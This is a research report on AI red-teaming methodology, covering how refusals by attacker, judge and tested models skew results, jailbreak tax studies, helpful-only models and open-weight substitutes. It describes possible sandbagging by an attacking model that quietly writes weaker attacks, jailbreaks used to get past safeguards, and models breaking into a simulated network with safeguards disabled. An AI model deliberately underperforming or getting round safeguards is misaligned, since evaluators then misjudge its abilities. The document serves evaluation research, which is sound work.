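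When the target's session also wrote the attacks, success fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and the share of individual steps refused rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. The critic worked the same way in both arrangements, so the loss must have arisen when the model turned its diagnosis into an attack. Success fell more for direct misuse (22.3 points) than for indirect prompt injection (14.0 points).

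These averages combine three quite different patterns. The next table lists the success rate with a separate attacker first, then with the target's own session as the attacker. The target's session is the critic in both cases.

| Model and agent software | Tasks with a refusal when the target wrote the attacks | Direct misuse | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | About 71–80%, as in every arrangement | 43.5% → 38.1% | 43.0% → 41.3% |
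| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 3.6% | 85.5% → 60.6% | 66.1% → 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 84.0% | 86.2% → 56.7% | 61.4% → 42.7% |

With OpenClaw, refusals are an obvious explanation, since GPT-5.1 had almost never refused when a separate session wrote the attacks. Even there, some of the 84% of tasks with refusals must also have included a successful attack, as one would expect if a refused turn often delays success without preventing it.

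The second row is more worrying for evaluators, because anyone who only counted refusals would have concluded that the attacker was working normally. GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks with the OpenAI software, but it still lost about 25 points on direct misuse. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability without openly refusing. An attack may look like a real attempt but leave out a change that the model itself had identified as necessary. They add that they can't establish a motive from behaviour alone. The different contexts could also explain the drop. The separate attacker had a history devoted to attacking, while the target's session was full of instructions to serve a customer, and a model might write worse attacks in the second setting without holding anything back.

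These results only partly support giving evaluators helpful-only models. They show that an attacking model that refuses can make a target look considerably safer than it is, a problem that a helpful-only attacker should prevent. But the separate attacker that reached 63.2% was the same refusal-trained model. For GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw, starting a new session, which anyone with an ordinary account can do, cut refusals from 84% to about zero. Kang and colleagues did not test a helpful-only attacker, so it is unknown whether one would have beaten 63.2%.

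Gemini is the better case for a helpful-only model, because separating the sessions did little to reduce its refusals. Its success rate on direct misuse was also about half that of GPT-5.1. Since Gemini was both attacker and target, the low rate could mean that it resisted well or attacked badly. A helpful-only attacker could help show which, but so could using GPT-5.1 to attack Gemini.

The effect was smaller with a newer model, GPT-5.5, which lost between 2.4 and 10.6 points on a selected subset of tasks when the target wrote its own attacks. This is weak evidence that the problem is fading, because the tasks were selected.

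The paper's reporting checklist also lists some basic details as still to be specified, including the number of tasks, the number of attempts allowed and the criteria for detecting refusals. The appendix gives identical detailed results for telecoms and office workflows, so at least one set must be wrong. The main result has the same direction for every model and area of work tested, so its direction is more credible than its exact size.

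### An attacker trained not to refuse

The 85% refusal rate in the worked example comes from Owiredu-Ashley (2026). *ADVERSA* reports that GPT-4 refused about that share of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. This is the most striking figure on attacker refusals but one of the least reliable, because Owiredu-Ashley doesn't say how many requests were tested and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

Owiredu-Ashley responded by training an open-weight model to write attacks, then used it to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley tested five goals on each target, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a successful attack, three of them in the first round.

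The purpose-trained attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini about malicious code. Owiredu-Ashley rightly warns that such refusals make a target look more resistant than it is. The effect was probably slight here, since the attacker refused in only 3 of the 41 rounds across the five Gemini conversations. The small sample is a bigger problem, because one more successful attack would have raised Gemini's failure rate from 20% to 40%.

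The rules for ending a conversation could matter more than the occasional lost turn. In this experiment, two refusals in a row by the attacker would have ended the conversation. This rule never stopped the purpose-trained attacker before its ten rounds were up. But an attacker that refused at random 85% of the time would refuse both of its first two turns in 72% of conversations, and the target would be scored as having resisted attacks it never received.

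Training away refusals left another failure, which Owiredu-Ashley calls attacker drift. In earlier runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 rounds and began to copy the target's friendly tone. By the end, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. This probably happened because the attacker had been trained only on single attacks, not long conversations. Before the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and instructed the attacker to stick to its goal.

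In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from open-weight attackers and ran into a different problem. Some of the models answered the harmful question themselves instead of getting the target to answer it, and needed further training to stop. A helpful-only model might make the same mistake, because it too will answer the question. An attacker therefore has to be willing to attack and also understand that its task is to get the answer from the target.

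### The missing comparison

The obvious way to measure how much refusal training weakens an attacker would be to have helpful-only and refusal-trained versions of the same model attack the same targets, in separate sessions with the same number of turns, and compare their success. No such comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though companies that have both versions could easily have run one privately.

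More often, researchers avoid the problem by using attackers that don't refuse. Panfilov and colleagues write that safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red teaming, and they removed refusals from all 22 of their attackers so that refusals would not confound the results. Franco chose refusal-free attackers for the same reason. This was sensible for what they wanted to study, but their hundreds of thousands of attacks contain no information about how much refusals would have weakened the red teaming.

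Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only model in two experiments, once as a fixed attacker and once as the starting point for training a better one. Neither experiment compared it with a refusal-trained version. For the final GPT-Red, they started from GPT-5.5, which they also used as a baseline. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when each wrote a single attack for scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. If this was the ordinary GPT-5.5, as the name suggests, its refusal training did not stop it from attacking competently.

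GPT-Red did even better. In a set of ten data-theft tasks, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. But GPT-Red had practiced attacking an enormous amount, so its lead can't be attributed to fewer refusals.

It may also be unusually easy to get a refusal-trained model to write prompt injections. An attack on an office agent can look like an ordinary email with an odd request in it, whereas an attack meant to extract weapons advice is openly about weapons. Kang and colleagues found smaller losses for indirect prompt injection, which fits this explanation. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that seek forbidden content. The comparison with a helpful-only attacker would be most useful for those attacks.

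In another experiment, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models showed almost no reluctance when each made 100 attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. The instructions described the work as an authorised security test, and no refusal persisted after one follow-up prompt. However, the target was a server rather than an AI model, and the attacking models were mostly small or old. Erdem also didn't test the models without the statement of authorisation, so the experiment can't show how much that statement mattered.

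Reported refusal rates for attacking models run from roughly zero to 85%, depending on the model, the task and the software around the model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an ordinary model will refuse to attack or that it will cooperate. The easiest way to find out is to ask it for a few dozen attacks on each topic before the test begins.

### Judges that refuse or misjudge

The judge can distort the result too. If it declines to grade a dangerous response and the software records that as "not harmful", the test misses a response it was meant to find. Owiredu-Ashley argues that judges' refusal training conflicts with their task, but the experiment gives little sign of this. Three models made about 336 judgements, and the only failures reported were two replies that broke off early, both with usable scores. However, only four conversations produced seriously harmful answers, so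 the judges rarely saw anything they were likely to refuse.

Misjudgement is a much better documented problem. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Only five papers had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges from these papers to the same outputs, so any differences came from the judging alone.

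One author labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and found 48 successful attacks, or about 4.6%. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the target. All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Some of the mistakes were crude. The simplest judge searched for phrases typical of a refusal and counted every response without one as a success, even an obvious joke. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. OpenAI's moderation tool was given only the response, not the request, and counted some refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs. It also missed 35 of the 48 real successes.

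Such errors can reverse a comparison. By the human labels, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama 2. Only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scoring threshold also affected the results. Success was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale, but 1.3% when they counted only the top score. A single person assigned the reference labels, so Wan and colleagues present them as one explicit standard and not as the truth.

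Judges built on the newest models also disagree. Franco sent every apparent success to five models from different companies and counted those that at least four judged harmful. Four of the judges each confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5% of the cases, but the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20.0%. Franco doesn't establish whether it applied a stricter standard or tended not to engage with the material. Opus 4.8 would have looked slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one vote had been enough, but Fable 5.1 looked three times as weak as Opus 4.8 when the verdict had to be unanimous.

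A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. In the hand-labelled sample, the phrase-matching judge counted 27 of the 992 failed attacks (2.7%) as successes. If it made such errors independently over ten turns, it would report a success on about 24% of tasks even if every attack failed. Errors on the same task are probably correlated, so the real rate would be lower. An attacker's refusals lower the measured success rate while a judge's false alarms raise it, so a plausible score could result from two large errors that offset each other.

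A better judge is usually easier to get than a better attacker. Evaluators can save the responses and grade them again later with a different model or human readers, but if the attacker refuses to write an attack, there is no response to grade. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge inside the loop made little difference to whether any of 25 attacks worked. A more capable judge was better at picking the single best attack, but whether there was a good one to pick depended on the attacker.

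### How to report the results

The first step is to record every turn as a delivered attack, a refusal by the attacker or a technical failure. Technical failures are easy to overlook. An early draft of Erdem's study reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that every recorded refusal was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers, mislabelled by the software. These errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

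Evaluators can then calculate success over delivered attacks. In the worked example, this gives 10% per attack for all three attackers, as it should, because the target hasn't changed. To compare success per task, evaluators also need to deliver the same number of attacks on every task, adding turns to make up for refusals. Otherwise, an attacker that delivers two attacks on one task and ten on another will make the first task look harder.

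Evaluators should exclude only the attacker's refusals when they calculate the success rate. Franco also calculated success over only the attempts that the target answered. Under tree search, this changed the rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from 8.5% and 5.0% to 10.1% and 9.7%, nearly closing the gap between them. The adjusted rate shows how a model behaves once it engages, but it is an incomplete measure of safety because it excludes the attempts in which the target did no harm by not answering.

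Evaluators can't tell from logs whether an attacker is writing weak attacks on purpose or has drifted off its goal. They have to read a sample of the attacks, or rerun part of the test with a different attacker and see whether the score rises sharply. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, publish the judge's instructions, version and threshold, and check the judge against a small set of human-labelled responses. They also suggest using more than one judge when comparing models.

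Finally, evaluators should report refusals by topic and list any topic on which the attacker delivered no attacks as untested. A success rate over delivered attacks can't be calculated for those topics, and leaving them out of the average would hide the fact that the most dangerous subject wasn't tested. Testing it requires an attacker that will write those attacks, whether a helpful-only model, another model or a person.

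## How refusals hide what a tested model can do

Both the attacker and the model being tested can refuse. When an evaluator is measuring ability, a refusal doesn't show whether the tested model can do the task, and software that scores the refusal as a failure understates what the model can do.

A capability test on a model that refuses gives a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that solves 30 tasks out of 100 can solve at least those 30, lucky guesses aside, but the score doesn't show how many more it could solve. A lower bound is sometimes enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as when it writes a working exploit despite its refusal training. But a lower bound can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which is often what a developer wants to claim before a release.

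### Three causes of a low score

A model may fail a task because it can't do it, because it refuses, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Only the first of these is reassuring about what would happen if the safeguards failed.

A flat refusal is easy to recognise, but many refusals are now partial answers. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved towards what it calls safe-completions, in which the model answers as fully as the company considers safe, often only in general terms. An evaluator grading such an answer to a laboratory question will find steps missing, but can't tell from the answer alone whether the model withheld them or couldn't supply them.

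Refusals can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about exploits may look like such an account, so two teams could run the same test on the same model and get different scores. The date matters too. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tracks how AI services handle risky biology questions. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards.

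Sandbagging is the hardest of the three to detect because it looks like inability. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can learn more if they see the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. If the working reaches the right solution but the answer is wrong, the model probably could have answered correctly. However, a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. Evaluators can also pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that requires the same skill. A model that solves the harmless task but fails the dangerous one may be holding back, or it may know less about the dangerous subject.

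A helpful-only model removes most of the refusals, but taking away refusal training doesn't guarantee that the model will do its best.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks. (These numbers are invented.) The model refuses 40, attempts 60 and solves 30. The evaluator could report a score of 30%, counting refusals as failures, or 50%, leaving them out. The results allow a much wider range:

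| What the evaluator assumes | Tasks the model could solve |
|---|---|
| It would have failed every task it refused | 30 |
| It would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others | 50 |
| It would have solved every task it refused | 70 |
| It would have solved those, and it failed the other 30 on purpose | 100 |

If the model tried properly on the 60 tasks it attempted, its true ability on this test is between 30% and 70%. In general, if a model solves *s* tasks out of *n* and refuses *r*, its ability is between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *r*)/*n*. The width of that range is the refusal rate, so a longer test with the same share of refusals doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 tasks, random error would be very small, but the gap would still be 40 points. If sandbagging is possible, the results set no upper limit.

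The 50% figure is right only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others. There is little reason to expect that, since refusals depend on how dangerous a request looks. The figure is too high if the most dangerous-looking tasks are also the hardest, and too low if the model refuses easy tasks because of alarming wording.

If the developer's policy requires extra precautions for any model that can solve 60% of the tasks, these results don't show whether this model needs them. Rerunning the 40 refused tasks on a helpful-only version would probably settle the question. If it solved 10 of them, the total would be 40%, and if it solved 35, the total would be 65%.

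SecureBio ran into this problem when it tested a pre-release OpenAI model on laboratory methods in molecular biology. The model refused no questions and scored 56.2%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. Only Claude Opus 4 had a higher score, but it had refused over half the questions, and its score covered only the ones it answered. If it had refused exactly half and got 60% of the rest right, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 80% by answering every question. So the scores don't show which model was more capable.

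Refusals can even make a more capable model score lower than a less capable one. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same refusal rates on a capability test, Sol would score about 14% if it solved a third of the tasks it attempted, while Astra would score only 8.5% even if it solved every task it attempted.

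### The jailbreak tax

An evaluator who can't get a helpful-only model might try to jailbreak the ordinary one, that is, get it to answer a request it would normally refuse. If the jailbroken model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, but if it fails, the jailbreak may be the cause, because having to deal with a complicated attack may make a model worse at the task inside it.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. They couldn't easily do so with real dangerous requests, since grading the answers takes expertise and they had no unrestricted version for comparison. Instead they took questions with known answers, including 1,000 in biology and 1,000 in school mathematics, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by further training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of the original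 model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that fails to get an answer doesn't increase the tax.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the school math problems. In one experiment, the worst jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer didn't predict how good the answers were. An evaluator could therefore get past the safeguards every time and still be measuring a badly impaired model.

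Nikolić and colleagues also tested the own safeguards of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote mathematics problems to mention alarming subjects, so that the model refused most of them. To check that odd wording wasn't confusing the model, they wrote matching versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions. Some jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the alarming versions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

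Later work found that stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length, and just 2% under the strongest jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern across three sizes of Llama, but those models were older and much weaker than Opus 4.6.

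This weakens the case for helpful-only access somewhat. An evaluator with an excellent jailbreak could apparently measure a strong model's knowledge of biology to within a few percent. But few evaluators have one, and most of the jailbreaks in the study don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some losses were also much larger than the average. Opus 4.6's score on questions about planning DNA cloning experiments fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

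The losses were larger when the model worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that required using tools and delegating work. Because a helpful-only model has little reason to refuse, the jailbreak should cause nearly all of any loss. Without a jailbreak, the model scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary because they adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might do better. Even so, many of the most worrying capabilities involve long tasks like these.

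Evaluators can't simply correct for the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. The loss varies too much between jailbreaks, and calculating it requires the model's original accuracy, which evaluators can measure on genuinely dangerous tasks only with an unrestricted model. Nikolić and colleagues therefore suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training.

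### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows what evaluators can learn when safeguards don't interrupt the test. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

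| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline is the time GPT-6.2 Astra took on its fastest run, which cost about $50. Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher.

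Some of the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they had no login credentials. The range was smaller than most company networks, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which may have made the task harder. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a hardened network when they start with some access and no staff are monitoring it, but not whether they could get in from outside or avoid detection.

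A test with the safeguards on would probably not have shown even that much. Refusals are especially damaging in long tasks because a single one can end the whole attempt. If a model refuses 5% of steps at random and each refusal ends the run, even a highly skilled model will complete a 50-step attack at most about 8% of the time. The institute also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. They would have had little chance to do so in a run that stopped at an early refusal.

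The results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest cybersecurity category in its safety framework. If the institute had tested the safeguarded versions and they had failed, the failure would have been equally consistent with that rating and with the models being poor hackers.

Sol's failures are harder to interpret, even with the safeguards off. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. Sol may also have failed because it still refused some requests. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the models' cyber safeguards as disabled, which could mean either a helpful-only model or a permissive variant that still refuses some requests. The distinction could matter for Sol, which never won, though it hardly matters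 for the models that won every completed run.

### Comparing the two versions in a system card

The clearest evidence of how much refusals distort a test would be a system card that listed the scores and refusal rates of the helpful-only and deployed versions side by side. Developers have the material for this. For example, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, several snapshots with safety training, and the version it planned to release. But a full set of paired scores is hard to find in public. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns comes close, but covers only one type of task.

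Outsiders often can't reconstruct the comparison from what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that a detailed list of elicitation conditions was among the items they all reported poorly. Without those details, a reader may not know whether a low score came from a helpful-only model that tried and failed or from a deployed model that refused.

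Scores from the helpful-only and deployed versions of a model would be fairly easy to interpret together. If the helpful-only version solved 60% of the tasks while the deployed version solved 5% and refused most of the rest, safeguards would explain the low deployed score. If both solved 5% and neither refused much, the model would probably lack the ability, unless the evaluator had tested both versions badly. If the helpful-only version scored lower than the deployed one, perhaps because removing the refusals had damaged it, the deployed version's score would be the better lower bound on the model's ability.

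### What a helpful-only model can't show

Testing a helpful-only model still gives only a lower bound on what it can do, because its score depends on how well the evaluator draws out its abilities. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting each model. Without jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 scored 56.1% on a set of difficult science questions when they asked for an immediate answer and 85.9% with the best of the ten prompts. The questions were harmless, so refusals probably don't explain the 30-point difference. An evaluator who prompts a helpful-only model carelessly could lose as much information as one whose model often refuses.

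Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, may get more out of the model than any prompt. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, but an evaluator who can only send prompts to a helpful-only version can't. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the highest of their three levels of access. Helpful-only testing is therefore a better guide to what a user could get from a model after bypassing its safeguards than to what a well-equipped thief could train it to do.

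The helpful-only version is also just a stand-in for the released model. Evaluators can check how close the two are by giving both the same harmless tasks, which neither should refuse. If the scores match, the helpful-only version is probably a good proxy, but if the released model does better, the helpful-only version's scores on dangerous capabilities are probably too low as well.

Evaluators need a separate test to learn how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra comes from such a test. An attacker's chance of success could be higher or lower than the remaining 8.5%, because the attacker can keep trying after a refusal, and a classifier may still block the answer when the model agrees to help.

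## Whether other tools can replace a helpful-only model

An evaluator who can't get a helpful-only model has four main alternatives. They can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, apply for a permissive variant, have the developer run the test, or get permission to fine-tune the developer's model. How well each works depends on whether the evaluator needs the model as a target, an attacker or a judge.

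| Alternative | As the target | As the attacker | As the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | No, because it is a different model | Yes, for most tests | Yes |
| Permissive variant | Partly, in one field | Partly, mainly against software | Only in its own field |
| Test run by the developer | Yes for fixed tasks, if the evaluator can check the run | Yes, if the developer agrees to attack the chosen target | Yes, but rarely needed |
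| Fine-tuning access | Yes, at about the same risk as a helpful-only model | Yes, at about the same risk | Yes, but rarely needed |

### Open-weight attackers and judges

The best counts of how often open-weight attackers refuse come from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to train a better defender. The study trained small open-weight models to attack and defend at the same time. The same model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it, a classifier scores the exchange, and training rewards each side for beating the other. The attacker sometimes refused to write the attack, so Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 5,000 attacks from the second half of each model's training and counted the refusals.

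Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refused 25.27% of the time (1,144 of 4,527 attempts). A variant modified to remove refusals still refused 7.21% of the time (339 of 4,705). Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused only 10 times in 12,510 attempts in total. In the earlier example of ten turns with a 10% chance of success each, the variant's refusal rate would lower measured success from 65% to 62%, and the ordinary Llama's rate would lower it to 54%.

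The 7.21% probably overstates how often such a variant would refuse if an evaluator used it only to attack, because the weights that wrote the attacks were also being trained to defend. Training raised the variant's rate of safe responses to the plainly harmful requests in one test set from 1.4% to 84.6%. Liu and colleagues describe defender training affecting the attacker in this way in the ordinary Llama. The effect was also erratic. One saved copy of that model refused even to rework a history question about the Khmer Rouge, while another copy from the same stage of training refused nothing.

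Qwen's result is more useful to evaluators because these models still had their refusal training. On the same plainly harmful requests, the middle-sized Qwen responded safely 87.9% of the time and Llama 86.4%, but only Llama was reluctant to write attacks. How often a model refuses its users therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will write attacks, and some evaluators may not need to remove any refusals. However, the models were small and dated from 2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

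An attacker that never refuses can still be a poor one if it relies on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only to attack, against a fixed target, 214 of 248 sampled attacks (86.3%) used the same tactic. When attacker and defender trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%. An evaluator who trains a purpose-built attacker should check that it uses a range of tactics, because a target that resists its one tactic would look robust even if others would work.

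Newer open-weight models are much more capable, and some have weak safeguards, which makes them dangerous but also convenient for an evaluator who needs a model to act as an attacker. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the successor's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's findings on the earlier model are consistent with theirs.

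The remaining drawback is that a substitute may be less capable. Franco's open-weight attackers found weaknesses in Fable 5.1, so a weaker model can succeed against a stronger one. But when it fails, the evaluator can't be sure that a stronger attacker would have failed too. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 had stalled. A helpful-only model of the same generation may therefore still be worth having for the most thorough tests of a new model's safeguards.

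Judges are easier to replace. Liu and colleagues mostly used WildGuard, a small open classifier that labels requests and responses as harmful or harmless and detects refusals. It only has to output labels, so refusal is hardly an issue. When they retrained one Qwen model with Qwen3Guard, a newer open classifier, as the judge, 8 of 11 safety measures improved, and the average improvement across all 11 was 4.0%. Their method evidently didn't depend on one particular judge, though this doesn't show that either classifier labels every response correctly. A small classifier can't assess whether a laboratory protocol would work. An evaluator who needs to know that can consult a human expert, or use a large open-weight model if it is good enough at biology.

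### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model used as a red-teaming target might still be a fair guide to a closed model if the two were equally capable, so the size of the capability gap between them matters.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

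These figures depend on the date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters for evaluators who test models before release, because those models are ahead of anything in his comparison.

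The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In October 2026, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated break-ins. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so open-weight models may be catching up. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

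On Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, which is only a few months newer, succeeded in every run it completed. An evaluator who had tested only a model at Sol's level would have had no warning of what Astra could do. A weaker model's success is more informative than its failure, because if an open-weight model can complete a dangerous task, a closed model that is stronger in the same field probably can too.

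### What permissive variants still block

A permissive variant is the developer's own model, so evaluators who use it aren't testing the wrong one. But it removes refusals in only one field, and some remain even in that field.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company offered in May 2026, using the example of a request to demonstrate a publicly documented software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 refused or was blocked. Approved defenders got the same model with less sensitive classifiers, and it wrote a working demonstration for a test environment but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, agreed to try it on a live system.

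OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. This makes it close to the helpful-only model an evaluator would want. Its score on tasks such as finding flaws in source code or checking whether a flaw is exploitable may be a reasonable estimate of what GPT-5.5 could do without refusals.

Even for approved defenders, OpenAI's safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold in a system after breaking in), deploying malware, and exploiting other people's systems. There are good reasons to block all of these, but they are also much of what an intruder does after finding a flaw. A test of whether a model can take over a whole network would therefore stop at the first blocked step, however capable the model is.

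If a model is blocked at one stage of an operation, evaluators can partly get around this by testing each stage separately and starting the model past the blocked one. This would show how the model handles the other stages, but not whether it could have completed the blocked stage or kept a long operation going from start to finish.

A cybersecurity variant is also of limited use for attacking other AI models. OpenAI lists authorised red teaming among the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber, but by this it means testing computer systems. To test whether a chatbot will reveal dangerous information about biology, an evaluator needs an attacking model that will write about biology, and the cybersecurity variant may refuse. Developers have no obvious commercial reason to offer permissive variants for fields such as political influence campaigns.

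### Tests that the developer runs

If the developer runs an evaluator's tasks on its own helpful-only model, nobody outside the company needs access, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the tasks and report the results properly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates unverified test results from developers as providing very little confidence on their own. Having an outsider write the tasks helps, but the developer could still run the wrong snapshot, leave a classifier on, set up the tools badly or choose which run to report. Most of these could happen by accident.

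Choosing which run to report can have a large effect. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score on a single run will usually be within about five points of 50%. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 44%, which could be enough to bring the model under a danger threshold.

#### Logs and seeds

Complete logs would expose much of this. The developer would agree in advance how many runs to make, then hand over a transcript of every attempt, including crashed and abandoned ones. Charnock and colleagues argue that full transcripts could reveal whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. They could also show whether the model refused. Developers have sometimes offered much less. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal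 results. Such an attestation is useful, but it gives the evaluator nothing to examine.

Logs from dangerous tests can contain dangerous answers, so the developer may want to redact the logs or show them only on its premises. The evaluator also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the logs.

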